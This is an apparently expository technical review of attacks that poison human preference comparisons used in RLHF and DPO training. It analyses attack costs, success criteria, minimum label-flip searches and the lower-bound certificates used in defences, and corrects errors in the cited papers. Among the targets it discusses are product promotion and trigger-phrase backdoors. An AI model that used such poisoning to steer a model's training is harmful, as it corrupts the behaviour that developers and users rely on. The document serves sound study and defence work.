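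The quantity g(ε) is the largest error in the rewards that the reinforcement-learning algorithm can tolerate while finding a policy within ε of the best. The interface's rewards may be wrong by up to 2ε₀, so the proof sets ε₀ = g(ε)/2. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wang and colleagues show that g(ε) = ε/(4H) is small enough. With that choice, reward errors over H steps change the value of any policy by at most ε/4. A comparison of two policies can therefore be wrong by up to ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for ordinary learning error.

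The proof therefore gives a bound of d²/(g(ε)²α²), up to constants and logarithms. In the experiment, ε is 0.1 and H is 5, so g(ε) is 0.005. Since ε is 20 times g(ε), the corollary as written is too small by a factor of 400. This factor equals 16H², so it grows with the length of the task, reaching 40,000 at 50 steps, and can't reasonably be hidden in the notation as a constant. The error looks like a transcription slip, since Wang and colleagues' theorem on the number of queries has g(ε)², as does the theorem about the defence in the same draft. It doesn't affect the levelling off or the dependence on ε for a task of fixed length, but any number calculated from the corollary will be far too low.

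### More queries raise the count but not the share

In Yang and colleagues' simulation, redrawing changes roughly 51% of the answers about a step to the right, whatever the value of m. The local attack cost is about 51 with 100 queries and about 5,100 with 10,000.

A developer who doubles the number of queries therefore doubles the attack cost, but also doubles the human work that honest training requires. The extra queries offer little protection against an attacker whose software intercepts every answer, because altering more answers takes almost no extra effort. They do help against an attacker who can reach only a fixed number of answers per trajectory. Altering 51 answers can move the share by up to 51 percentage points if there are 100 answers, but by at most about half a point if there are 10,000.

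The number of falsified answers can also depend on the form of the question. Wang and colleagues extend their interface to people who rank K trajectories at once. One ranking that contains several copies of τ and τ₀ can replace up to K/2 separate comparisons. An attacker who falsifies that ranking alters only one answer, but the learner receives the same false information as it would from the separate comparisons. Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would rank identical copies independently, so this reduction may exist only in the model.

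### The grid experiment

The grid on which Yang and colleagues tested the attack has 11 by 11 cells. The agent starts each episode in the centre and takes five steps. At each step, it chooses one of five actions, with these mean rewards:

| Action | Right | Up | Stay | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The chosen action takes effect with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the agent moves in one of the four directions or stays, with equal probability. The best policy is to go right everywhere, and the attacker's target is to go down everywhere, which is the worst of the five actions. The simulated human compares single actions in particular cells, so a trajectory here is one cell with one action. Yang and colleagues set d to 605, the number of these pairs (121 × 5). They used UCBVI-BF as the learning algorithm, a standard method for small problems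 that tries actions whose value is still uncertain, and averaged the results over five runs.

Without an attack, the learner chose the best action in 97.7% of 25 million decisions. Under attack, it mostly went down instead. The number of attacked trajectories grew more slowly than the number of trajectories in training. Yang and colleagues plot the number of attacked trajectories instead of the global attack cost because, they say, the two differ only by a constant factor. This is very nearly true, because redrawing changes between 50% and 51.5% of the m answers, depending on the action.

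The levelling off is weak evidence, however, because the design guarantees it. An agent that starts in the centre and takes five steps can act only in the 41 cells within four moves of the centre. It can therefore try only 205 pairs, and 164 of these involve an action other than down. An interface that follows the four steps above queries each pair at most once, so the attacker has to attack at most 164 pairs, however long the run. The learner's switch from right to down is more informative because it shows that false answers about individual actions affect behaviour.

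The experiment also starts from a favourable reference trajectory, the action "down" in the central cell, which the target policy would produce. The other four actions all have nonzero mean rewards, so any of them would have violated the condition on the reference. If the learner had chosen its reference at random, as it does under the interface, with all five actions equally likely, the condition would have failed four times in five.

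### Eight trillion answers about one action

The attack theorems leave the constant in m unspecified, but the paper's theorem about its defence gives one. When the attacker's limit per trajectory is small enough, that theorem sets

m = 256 · d · ln(4d/δ) / (ε₀²α²).

With the experiment's values of d = 605, δ = 0.01, ε₀ = 0.0025 and α = 0.196, m is about 8 trillion queries for a single trajectory. The number is higher because the defence has to allow for tampering, but the steps of Wang and colleagues' proof for the interface without an attacker still lead to about 2 trillion, a quarter as many. At four seconds per comparison, roughly the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, one person would need about a million years to answer 8 trillion queries about one action in one cell.

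A computer can simulate the average of that many answers with a single random draw, but no developer could collect that many from people. The theorems show how the cost changes with d, ε₀ and α, but they can't provide a realistic estimate of how many answers an attacker would have to alter. They also don't cover a learner that asks far fewer questions. Such a learner might be easier to mislead, or its estimates might be too noisy for the attacker to steer it reliably.

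A rough calculation gives a more plausible figure for the grid. The manipulated rewards put every other action 0.2 below "down", so the learner doesn't need a tolerance of 0.0025 to tell them apart. 10,000 answers per pair are enough, since they give an estimated reward difference a standard error of about 0.02. If the learner queried all 164 pairs that need an attack, redrawing would alter about 830,000 answers over all of training. An attacker who changed answers in only one direction would need to alter about 230,000. The bound m · d for the same m is about 6 million, roughly seven times the expected number of answers altered by redrawing, because it also counts cells that the agent can't reach, trajectories that the attacker leaves alone, and redrawn answers that happen to match the original.

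Even 10,000 answers per action is far more than anyone collects in practice. The difficulty comes partly from using a table, because an answer about one cell gives no information about the others.

### Sublinear cost and its origin in bandit problems

Yang and colleagues present the slow growth of the attack count as part of the attack's success. They take this standard from research on bandits, the simplest form of reinforcement learning. A bandit learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward that depends on the arm. Bandit problems have no states or sequences of actions.

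Jun, Li and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, 2018) placed an attacker between the learner and its rewards. Whenever the learner chooses an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by enough to make that arm look worse than the target. The attacker's cost is the sum of these reductions. Over T rounds, the learner chooses the target arm T − o(T) times, where o(T) becomes negligible relative to T as T grows, and the total cost is only O(log T), at most proportional to the logarithm of T.

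The attack cost grows slowly because a good learner soon stops choosing arms that look inferior. It still tries them occasionally, in case its early estimates were wrong, and the attacker needs to alter the feedback only in those rounds. The logarithm of 100 million is twice the logarithm of 10,000, so extending a run from 10,000 rounds to 100 million only about doubles the cost. A learner that kept testing every arm equally often would force the attacker to alter the feedback in a fixed fraction of all rounds.

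Liu and Shroff (2019) adopted the same standard in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, with a logarithmic expected cost. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) formalizes the standard by defining an attack as successful if the learner chooses the target T − o(T) times and the cumulative cost is o(T).

In all three papers, the cost is the size of the changes to the rewards. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so an attacker can't change it by a small amount, and the natural cost is the number of comparisons changed. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) had already used a count for a different attack, in which the attacker replaces the learner's chosen arm with another before the environment responds. The cost is the number of rounds in which this happens. An attacker who knows which arm is worst can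 substitute it whenever the learner chooses a non-target arm, again at a cost of O(log T). Liu and Lai also co-wrote the paper on attacking human comparisons.

Other researchers extended attacks from bandits to full reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper on fixed datasets surveys this work and lists Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues' *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) both among attacks that alter rewards and among attacks that alter how actions lead to new states. The target in this setting is a whole policy instead of a single arm, but the argument for a low cost still applies if the attacker leaves the target policy's own rewards and transitions unchanged. The attacker then rarely needs to intervene once the learner settles on the target policy. The survey also covers dueling bandits, in which the learner chooses two arms and finds out only which one won.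 An attacker who corrupts those results is altering comparisons between arms rather than between whole trajectories.

The argument fails when the target is so poor that the attacker has to improve its rewards. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, consider a target arm that always brings the greatest possible loss. The attacker cannot make the other arms look worse than the target, so it has to reduce the target's loss whenever the learner picks it, which the attacker wants to happen often. The attack on comparisons has a similar weakness because it never raises the reward of a target trajectory. If the target behaviour has a true reward of zero, the manipulated reward is zero everywhere, and the learner has no reason to prefer the target.

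Yang and colleagues use the bandit standard, but their cost levels off mainly because the Preference-to-Reward interface stops requesting feedback. At a fixed accuracy, the global attack cost therefore stays below a constant, which is even better for the attacker than logarithmic growth. In a bandit attack, by contrast, every choice brings a new reward, so the attacker has to keep watching for as long as the learner runs.

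Other online learners request comparisons throughout training. P-OMLE, which Wang and colleagues also describe, requests one in every round, although it reduces the number of queries by building the comparisons directly into the learning method. Against this learner, an attacker would have to rely on the bandit argument and hope that it soon stops producing trajectories that need altering.

The constant for the interface also holds only for a fixed accuracy ε. For tabular problems, Wang and colleagues bound the number of training episodes in proportion to H³d/ε² and the number of queries in proportion to H²d²/(α²ε²), leaving out logarithms. Both bounds scale with 1/ε², so if a developer trains four times as long in order to halve ε, the bound on the attack cost also quadruples. The bounds therefore guarantee sublinear cost when a learner continues training after reaching its chosen accuracy,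 but they allow the attack cost to grow in proportion to training when the learner uses longer training to become more accurate.

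## What it means for the manipulation to succeed

An attack cost is defined for a particular result, and it can be lower if the attacker accepts a less exact result. Researchers define the result in at least five ways. In the definitions, π† is the target policy, π̂ is the learned policy, r† is the manipulated reward, and V†(π) is the expected reward of policy π under r†. If the policies have numerical parameters, θ† and θ̂ are the parameters of the target and learned policies.

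| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| The target policy is optimal | V†(π†) ≥ V†(π) for every policy π |
| The learned policy is near-optimal | V†(π̂) ≥ V†(π†) − ε |
| The learned policy is close to the target | the distance between π̂ and π† is at most ε |
| The parameters or the training gradient fit the target | the distance between θ̂ and θ† is at most ε, or the gradient of the training loss at θ† has length at most ε |
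| An observable behaviour changes | for example, the model recommends a product in more than half of its answers |

The success tolerance is how far the learned policy can be from the target while the attack still counts as successful. Papers usually call it ε, but it can be measured in reward, probability, parameter distance or gradient length.

### An optimal target

The first criterion describes the altered feedback, not the learner, and other policies can be equally good under r†. Nika and colleagues rule out ties by requiring the target to beat every other policy by a fixed margin. Such a margin is possible only among deterministic policies, because a randomized policy that departs from the target once in a million steps earns almost the same reward. Checking the policies that differ from the target in a single state is enough. With 121 states and five actions, there are 484 of these,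 compared with 5¹²¹ deterministic policies in total.

A learner that finds the exact best policy then adopts the target, but one that is penalized for departing from its reference policy doesn't match the target exactly, because it keeps some probability on every response the reference policy might give.

Whether the attack succeeds also depends on whether people compare whole trajectories or single actions. For the online attack, Yang and colleagues prove that the target policy is optimal when people compare whole trajectories, but their simulation compares single actions. Suppose a five-step task starts at random in a poor place or a rich one, and the target policy is to stay put, which earns 0.1 per step in the poor place and 0.9 in the rich one. When people compare single actions, the attack sets the reward for moving to zero. Starting from the poor place, staying earns 0.5 in total,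 while moving to the rich place and staying there earns 3.6, so the target policy is not optimal. With whole trajectories, the attack would give zero to any trajectory that includes a move, and staying would be best. The problem doesn't arise in the simulated grid because each action has the same mean reward in every cell.

### From a near-optimal policy to a close one

Yang and colleagues measure the distance between policies by total variation over trajectories:

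TV(π̂, π†) = ½ Σ_τ |P(τ|π̂) − P(τ|π†)|.

The total variation distance between the trajectory distributions of the learned and target policies is zero if both policies give every trajectory the same probability and one if they have no trajectory in common. For a deterministic target, the distance equals the probability that, at least once in an episode, the learned policy takes an action the target wouldn't take.

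They acknowledge that a policy within ε of the best under r† need not act like the target. Their next theorem, IV.3 in the draft, is meant to close this gap. It states that any such policy satisfies TV(π̂, π†) ≤ ε/H, where H is the number of steps.

A task with one state, one step and two actions disproves the theorem. The target action has a true reward of 0.1, and the attack lowers the other action's reward to zero. The reference trajectory is the target action, so the attack's condition on the reference holds. A policy that never takes the target action earns zero, which is within ε = 0.1 of the best reward. By the theorem, this policy's distance from the target should be at most 0.1, but it is 1.

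The proof starts correctly. Let π̂(τ) be the product of the probabilities with which the learned policy takes the actions in τ. Near-optimality then gives

Σ P(τ|π†) · r*(τ) · (1 − π̂(τ)) ≤ ε,

where the sum covers the trajectories that the target policy can produce and r* is the true reward. The draft then argues that this holds for every true reward, so it must hold when r*(τ) = H for all these trajectories. Dividing by H gives the theorem. But the learned policy depends on the reward. The inequality holds for each reward together with a policy that is near-optimal under it, and the proof changes the reward while keeping the old policy. In the example, this step turns the true statement 0.1 × 1 ≤ 0.1 into the false one 1 × 1 ≤ 0.1.

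The repair is to divide by a reward that the trajectories actually have. If r_min is the smallest true reward of any trajectory the target policy can produce, and it is above zero, then

TV(π̂, π†) ≤ ε / r_min.

The two-action example reaches this bound, so no better bound in terms of ε and r_min is possible. A rare bad trajectory doesn't have to ruin the guarantee, because if the target produces trajectories worth less than c with total probability p, the distance is at most p + ε/c.

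In the grid simulation, H is 5 and ε is 0.1, so the theorem as written gives a maximum distance of 0.02. Going down five times has a total reward of 1.0, so the repaired bound for whole trajectories is 0.1. The guarantee is weaker still with single-action comparisons. Each departure from "down" lowers the total reward by 0.2, so a policy can make one such departure in half of all episodes and still be within 0.1 of the best total reward. The simulated learner mostly went down, but this result doesn't follow from the theorem.

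### Why very bad targets are harder to teach

To guarantee a distance of at most t, the attacker needs the learner to reach an accuracy of ε = t · r_min, where r_min is the value of the target's worst trajectory. For t = 0.1, the required ε is 0.1 if r_min is 1.0, but 0.01 if r_min is 0.1. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, the bound on the global attack cost grows as 1/ε², so it is about 100 times higher for the target with the lower r_min. As r_min approaches zero, the bound grows without limit. The attacker also doesn't control how accurately the learner trains. If the developer stops at ε = 0.1, there is no theoretical guarantee for a target with an r_min of 0.1.

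This limits the attack where it would do the most damage, since people would most want to avoid the targets with the lowest true reward. An attacker could get the original bound of ε/H by also altering the answers about target trajectories so that each appeared to be worth H, but the present attack leaves those answers unchanged.

The theorem's bound is correct in the opposite direction, from closeness in policy to closeness in value. All rewards lie between zero and H, so two policies at total variation distance t differ in expected reward by at most H · t. If the target policy is optimal under r†, a learned policy within total variation distance ε/H of it is therefore within ε of optimal.

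### Distances between policies

Nika and colleagues use a summed absolute difference instead:

‖π − π'‖₁ = Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a |π(a|s) − π'(a|s)|,

where ρ(s) is the probability that a task starts in state s. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, this is exactly twice the total variation, so a tolerance of 0.1 in one measure corresponds to 0.2 in the other.

The two measures can differ widely for longer tasks. Suppose the target policy is deterministic and the learned policy departs from it 1% of the time in every state. The summed difference is 0.02 for any task length, but the total variation over trajectories rises from about 0.05 for five steps to about 0.63 for 100 steps, because small departures accumulate.

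Nika and colleagues limit the summed difference to ε in their general formulation, but in their specific problems for RLHF and DPO they limit its square to ε. In those problems, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a summed difference of 0.1.

For RLHF with a penalty, they replace this condition with a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the learned policy from the target, which is easier to work with. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared summed difference is at most twice the divergence, measured in natural logarithms, so keeping the divergence below ε/2 is enough. Their lemma allows about 1.39ε, which is too much, apparently because the constant ended up on the wrong side of the inequality. A small summed difference does not guarantee a small divergence. If the target gives a response a probability of 0.001 and the learned policy makes it almost impossible, the summed difference can be very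 small while the divergence is arbitrarily large.

### From the gradient to the policy

In their work on fixed datasets, Yang and colleagues state the attacker's goal as a small summed difference, then replace it with a condition on the training gradient. Training stops where the gradient of the loss is zero. If the altered comparisons make the gradient exactly zero at the target θ†, and it is zero nowhere else, the learner ends at θ†. If the gradient at θ† is small but not zero, the learner ends nearby only if the loss curves enough.

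Strong convexity supplies the curvature. A loss is m-strongly convex if its gradient changes by at least m for every unit of distance between two sets of parameters. The gradient at θ̂ is zero, so a gradient of length ε at θ† means that

‖θ̂ − θ†‖ ≤ ε/m.

The last step is to convert the parameter distance into a difference between policies. Both papers study log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features. Nika and colleagues show that if no feature vector is longer than one, the summed difference is at most twice the parameter distance. If the gradient has length ε, the summed difference is therefore at most 2ε/m.

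The guarantee can be weak if m is small. The loss includes a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_μ‖², where θ_μ holds the parameters of the reference policy, and this makes m at least λ. The penalty is the only source of curvature where the comparisons provide no information. Suppose the dataset has no comparisons for some prompt with two possible responses. The reference policy chooses equally between them, and the target almost always chooses the first, with a log-odds of 10. If λ is 0.001 and one parameter sets the log-odds, the gradient at the target has a length of only 0.01, yet the learner stays at the reference and chooses the first response half the time. The argument doesn't apply to a neural network, whose loss usually isn't convex in its weights.

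Close policies don't guarantee close parameters either. Nika and colleagues claim that they do, up to a constant, whenever the responses' feature vectors span the parameter space. For example, one prompt could have two responses with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), which satisfy this condition. The policy depends only on the difference between the two parameters, so (0, 0) and (5, 5) both give a 50–50 choice despite being about 7 apart. The proof subtracts the average feature vector from each response's features and relies on the results still spanning the space, but here they both lie on one line.

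The error affects their lower bound on added comparisons. If the reference policy has parameters (0, 0), the target has (5, 5) and there is no other data, the learner follows the target policy without any attack. For a small enough tolerance, the lower bound is still at least two. Restricting the features so that different parameters can't give the same policy isn't enough, because policies that choose a response 99.99% and 99.9999% of the time are almost identical but have very different parameters. The parameters would also have to stay within a fixed range.

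### Observable behaviour

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so experimenters usually measure one behaviour instead. The attack might promote or demote one item, make answers longer, or make the model respond differently to a trigger phrase.

A learned policy close to the target in total variation shows the target's behaviour at nearly the same rate, since the probability of any event differs by at most the distance. If the target recommends a product in 60% of answers and the distance is 0.05, the learned policy recommends it in at least 55%. Averages differ by at most the distance times the range, so if answers have up to 1,000 words, a distance of 0.05 can change the mean length by at most 50 words.

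A model can meet a behavioural criterion, such as how often it recommends a product, without matching the full target policy, because very different policies can recommend the product equally often. Meeting the behavioural criterion may therefore require a smaller attack budget. Whether an attack meets it also depends on the test. In work by Hillel and colleagues, manipulated ratings changed a model's answers to multiple-choice questions but not to open ones.

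Averaging a distance over prompts can also hide the effect of a rare trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and the attack completely changes the response to that prompt, the summed difference from an unattacked model is only 0.0002. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model on which the trigger has no effect would count as a successful copy of one on which it works. To measure such an attack, a researcher has to test the triggered prompts separately or take the largest difference over all prompts.

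### What a looser tolerance saves

The earlier example of 1,000 comparisons between A and B, 700 of which favour A, shows how much the choice of criterion can change the cost. Suppose DPO trains on them with β = 1, no penalty on the parameters and a reference policy that chooses A and B equally often. The learned policy then chooses A as often as the comparisons favour it. A target of 40% takes 300 flips to reach exactly. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a single parameter equal to the log-odds of A, the cost depends on what the tolerance applies to:

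| Quantity that must be at most 0.1 | Highest probability of A allowed | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length at the target | 40.01% | 300 |
| Parameter distance | 42.4% | 276 |
| Summed absolute difference | 45% | 250 |
| Total variation | 50% | 200 |
| Squared summed absolute difference | 55.8% | 142 |

The dataset, target and stated tolerance are the same in every row, but the highest number of flips is more than twice the lowest. An attacker who only wants the model to choose B more often than A needs 201 flips. Changes in the set-up also affect the rows differently. With ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the gradient criterion would allow A a probability of only 40.001%, while the limits on policy distance would stay the same. Doubling the feature values would halve the parameter needed for a given policy and so loosen the parameter criterion.

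Yang and colleagues' lower bound for fixed datasets shows the effect of tolerance in general. If g is the length of the gradient at the target before the attack, the number of flips is at least

(g − ε) / (2β),

because one flip changes the gradient by at most 2β. Each unit of tolerance therefore lowers the bound by 1/(2β). In the example, g is 300, so a gradient tolerance of 0.1 requires at least 150 flips by this bound. The last row of the table needs only 142. There is no contradiction, because a small gradient is sufficient for a close policy but not necessary, and the bound applies only to attacks that meet the gradient criterion.

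For additions, the saving can be proportionally larger. Nika and colleagues find that when the attacker writes the entire dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring the parameters within a distance ε of the target is proportional to (D − ε)², apart from rounding, where D is the distance from the reference parameters to the target. Covering half the distance therefore takes about a quarter as many comparisons as covering all of it.

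Costs reported under different criteria therefore can't be ranked directly. An attack that needs 250 flips to achieve a small summed difference isn't necessarily more efficient than one that needs 300 to achieve a small gradient. Converting between criteria requires constants such as m and r_min, and usually gives only a one-sided bound.

A tolerance also needs to be small compared with the distance between the original policy and the target. In tests on the Stanford Human Preferences data, Yang and colleagues' attacks produced policies about 0.012 from the target, and in one matched test the attacked policy was about 0.224 from the policy trained on the original data. If both figures hold for the same run, the original policy was between 0.212 and 0.236 from the target, so an attacker who flipped no labels would have succeeded under a tolerance of 0.25.

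## The fewest label flips that reach a chosen target

When the attacker can change only the labels in a fixed dataset, the minimum attack cost is the smallest number of label flips that makes the learner adopt the target policy. Yang and colleagues study this minimum for DPO with log-linear policies and judge success by the training gradient at the target. Under those conditions, finding the smallest set of flips means picking as few vectors as possible from a list so that they add up to a given total.

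### Why a flip always has the same effect

For a log-linear policy, let ψ(x, y) be the features of response y to prompt x, and let θ be the weights on them, which are the policy's parameters. For a comparison between y₁ and y₂, let

Δψ = ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂) and p = σ(β Δψ·(θ − θ_μ)),

where θ_μ holds the weights of the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the current policy implies that a person prefers y₁ with probability p. If the label favours y₁, the DPO loss on this comparison is −log p, and its gradient is

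−β(1 − p) Δψ.

After a flip, the loss is −log(1 − p), and its gradient is

βp Δψ.

Subtracting the first gradient from the second leaves β Δψ. The probability p cancels, so flipping the label shifts the gradient by the same vector whatever the current weights are.

Suppose β is 1 and the policy gives p = 0.9. The honest label contributes −0.1 Δψ to the gradient, and the flipped label contributes 0.9 Δψ. With p = 0.5, the contributions are −0.5 Δψ and 0.5 Δψ. The flipped label contributes more when the policy already ranks the pair correctly, but the honest label it replaces contributes less by the same amount, so the flip changes the gradient by Δψ in both cases.

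Both the attacker and a defender can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training starts. Yang and colleagues have since built defences that discard or downweight the comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect.

### Adding vectors up to a total

For comparison i, let vᵢ be β times the winner's features minus the loser's features. Let g† be the gradient of the unaltered loss at the target weights θ†. If training is to end at the target, the gradient there must be zero after the attack, so the attacker needs the smallest set F of comparisons for which

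Σ vᵢ = −g†, summing over the comparisons in F.

With a tolerance of ε, the sum may miss −g† by a distance of up to ε.

In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, 700 of them for A, let β be 1 and the single feature be 1 for A and 0 for B. The gradient at the 40% target is 1,000 × 0.4 − 700 = −300. Each flip of an answer from A to B adds 1 to the gradient, so the attacker needs 300 flips to bring it to zero.

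This case is easy because the useful vectors are all identical. When they differ, even deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. This is true even with one feature, when the vectors are plain numbers and the exact problem becomes the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Checking every possibility is impractical even for small datasets, since there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 10 comparisons out of 401. But NP-hardness describes the worst cases and offers little protection, because an attacker needs only a good enough answer on one particular dataset.

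There may also be no suitable set of label flips. N comparisons can be labeled in 2^N ways, so training can produce at most 2^N different policies, while the target weights vary continuously. Almost every target is therefore impossible to reach exactly, so a tolerance is necessary in practice. Moving the target closer to the honestly trained policy usually shortens g†, but the available vectors may still be unable to cancel it. Yang and colleagues assume that a successful set exists and ask how small it can be.

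### The lower bound and the missing factor of two

The lower bound given earlier, (‖g†‖ − ε)/(2β), assumes that feature vectors have length at most 1. Two such vectors can be at most 2 apart, as 1 and −1 are, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. In the example, responses A and B have features 1 and 0, which differ by only 1, so each flip shifts the gradient half as much as the bound allows. The bound is therefore 150, half the true minimum. Dividing ‖g†‖ − ε instead by the length of the longest vector vᵢ in the dataset gives 300/1 = 300, the true minimum.

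Using B is also safer, because real features are often longer than one. In the test by Yang and colleagues on 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, β was 1 and the longest vector was about 3.47 long. If flipping that comparison alone reaches a target exactly, g† has length 3.47, and the formula with 2β gives a minimum of 1.74 flips, which rounds up to two. The theorem is sound, but these features don't meet its condition.

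Even with the correct B, the bound can be far too low when the vectors point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 add up to a shift of length 2 if they point in the same direction, but only about 1.4 if they are at right angles.

### The target gradient is not a fixed number

Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller β weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed g† may take more flips. For a fixed target policy, however, g† also changes with β. The part of g† that comes from the comparisons contains the same factor β as each flip, so the factor cancels when that part is divided by the effect of a flip. For this part, β then affects the number of flips only through p.

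In the example, the learner reaches a given policy only if a particular share of answers favours A, and that share depends on β.

| β | Length of g† for the 40% target | Shift per flip | Flips for a 40% target | Flips for a 60% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 0.1 | 210 | 190 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 100 |
| 2 | 785 | 2 | 392 | 8 |

For the 40% target, a smaller β reduces the number of flips needed. With a low β, a small majority produces a strong preference in the policy, so the attacker only needs to bring the share down to about 49%. If g† had stayed at 300, a β of 0.1 would have required 3,000 flips, three times the size of the dataset. For the 60% target, a smaller β increases the number of flips needed, because with β = 2 the policy trained on unaltered labels already chooses A about 60% of the time.

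The size of the dataset has a similar effect. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so ten times as many answers in the same proportions make g† ten times as long. A penalty on the weights adds λ(θ† − θ_μ) to g†, and this term doesn't grow with the data. Some training code averages the loss, as Yang and colleagues do in their paper on defences. Each flip then shifts the gradient by vᵢ/N, so using the average gradient in the formula for the summed loss would underestimate the number of flips needed by a factor of N.

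### Proving that K flips are not enough

Yang and colleagues give two conditions, either of which rules out every attack with at most K flips. Both compare the shift the attacker needs with the largest shift that K flips could produce.

One condition uses the spectral norm ‖V‖, the largest factor by which the matrix V of all the vectors vᵢ can stretch a list of coefficients. A list with K ones and otherwise zeros has length √K, so no attack succeeds if

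‖g†‖ − ε > √K · ‖V‖.

The other uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine of the angle between any two of the vectors. It is 1 if two of them lie on the same line and 0 if all are at right angles. No attack succeeds if

(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

In the example, ‖V‖ is √1,000, or about 31.6, and the spectral condition rules out attacks of up to 89 flips. This is weaker than the simple lower bound, which rules out attacks of up to 149 flips. The coherence condition, with B = 1 and μ = 1, rules out attacks of up to 299 flips and so gives the exact minimum of 300.

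The coherence condition also shows how the geometry of the features affects the number of flips needed. Suppose g† has length 10 and every vector has length 1. If all the vectors may be parallel, the condition requires at least 10 flips. With a coherence of 0.197, it requires at least 21, and with vectors at right angles, at least 100. Features that make many comparisons look alike therefore allow attacks with fewer flips, because flips on different prompts can all push in the same direction. In a random sample of 401 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, the coherence was 0.807. Coherence measures only the most similar pair, so this value makes the certificate weak but doesn't show that most pairs are similar.

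These guarantees apply to any attack method, but they depend on knowing the attacker's target, which a defender doesn't know. They also rule out only a small gradient at θ†, and a policy can be close to the target without one.

With a suitable ε, the certificate also covers closeness in weights. In the example, the gradient changes by at most 250 per unit of θ, so any attack that brings the learned weight within 0.1 of the target must leave a gradient of at most 25 at the target. Setting ε to 25 gives a lower bound of 275 flips, and the true minimum is 276.

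### Two searches and their tests

Yang and colleagues propose two methods of searching for flips. The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack seeks to minimise

‖Σ vᵢ + g†‖² + M² · (number of flips),

where M sets the price of a flip. If an exact attack exists and its smallest version has K* flips, then a low enough M makes that version the minimum. The condition is that, for every k below K*, the best set of k flips misses the total by a distance whose square exceeds M²(K* − k). At too high a price, the formula favours doing nothing, and the researchers prove that no single M works for every dataset.

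The search simplifies the problem by letting a comparison count more than once. A separate theorem shows that a high enough M prevents this at the true minimum, but the other guarantee requires a low M. In the synthetic test, M had to be at least 1.69 for the theorem and below about 0.68 for the other guarantee. On Stanford Human Preferences, the thresholds were 6.72 and 1.32. No value of M met both conditions in either test. The method also finds only an approximate minimum, and its worst-case error grows exponentially with the number of comparisons.

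The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack works within a limit of K flips and tries to bring the sum within ε of the total. If the total comes from a set of K* flips, this search is certain to recover that set when ε is small enough and

μ < b / ((2K* − 1)B),

where b is the length of the shortest vector. The condition is strict. With a coherence of 0.197 and vectors of equal length, it covers sets of up to three flips.

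Both searches did better than their guarantees. On 20 synthetic vectors with five planted flips, the lattice search recovered almost all of them for M below 0.68, then got worse quickly as M rose further. On 200 synthetic vectors, the pursuit search recovered every planted set of up to three flips, and its accuracy declined gradually for larger sets.

For the real data, the researchers used DistilBERT, a small language model that they left unchanged, to convert prompts and responses from Stanford Human Preferences into 768 features. The lattice search recovered nearly all of seven planted flips among 50 comparisons when M was small. The pursuit search was tested on ten planted flips among 401 comparisons. It did better on a subset chosen for low coherence (0.263) than on the random subset, where extra flips sometimes moved its result further from the total. In a case that both searches solved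 exactly, the lattice search took 0.69 seconds and the pursuit search took about 0.00014 seconds.

High coherence thus lets an attacker reach the target with fewer flips, because many flips push in similar directions. But it also makes the planted set harder for the attacker to identify, because other sets have similar effects.

The attacked policies' distance from the target, about 0.012, is a poor measure of search quality, because it changed only mildly even when the lattice search missed most of the planted flips. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training subsets, on which different flips can lead to similar policies. They also point out that the distance from the honestly trained policy, 0.224 in the case both searches solved, is about 19 times as large. But the two numbers can't come from the same comparison, because in that case the search recovered the planted flips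 exactly. The attacked dataset was therefore identical to the one that defines the target, and only randomness in training could have separated the resulting policies.

A more basic limit is that the researchers created each target by adding up the vectors of randomly chosen flips. This tests whether a search can recover a known answer. It doesn't show how many flips attackers would need to reach a target they wanted, such as praise for a product, or whether any set of flips would reach it. The seven flips that moved the policy by 0.224 were also a large share of the training subset (14%).

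### Allowing fractions of a flip

Kusaka and colleagues avoid this hard search by using an idealised cost that measures changes in label probabilities. Their learner fits a reward model that is linear in its features, r(x, y) = r·ψ(x, y). For pair i, let ηᵢ be the original probability that the label favours the first response, and η′ᵢ be that probability under an attack that already produces the desired reward model.

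At the best fit, the gradient of the loss is zero, which means that

Σ ηᵢ Δψᵢ = Σ σ(r·Δψᵢ) Δψᵢ.

The labels enter this equation only through the total on the left. Two sets of labels with the same total therefore produce the same reward model, however different they look record by record. The attacker can replace the original attack with the cheapest changes ζᵢ that keep the total:

minimise Σ |ζᵢ|
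subject to Σ ζᵢ Δψᵢ = Σ (η′ᵢ − ηᵢ) Δψᵢ and 0 ≤ ηᵢ + ζᵢ ≤ 1.

This is a convex programme, so every local minimum is also a global one. When β is 1 and there is no penalty on the weights, its equation is the same as Yang and colleagues', and the only difference is that flips may be fractional. Neither paper cites the other. Any set of whole flips that reaches the target exactly also satisfies the programme, so the programme's minimum is a lower bound on the number of whole flips needed to do so. This bound accounts for the length and direction of every vector, so it is never weaker than ‖g†‖/B.

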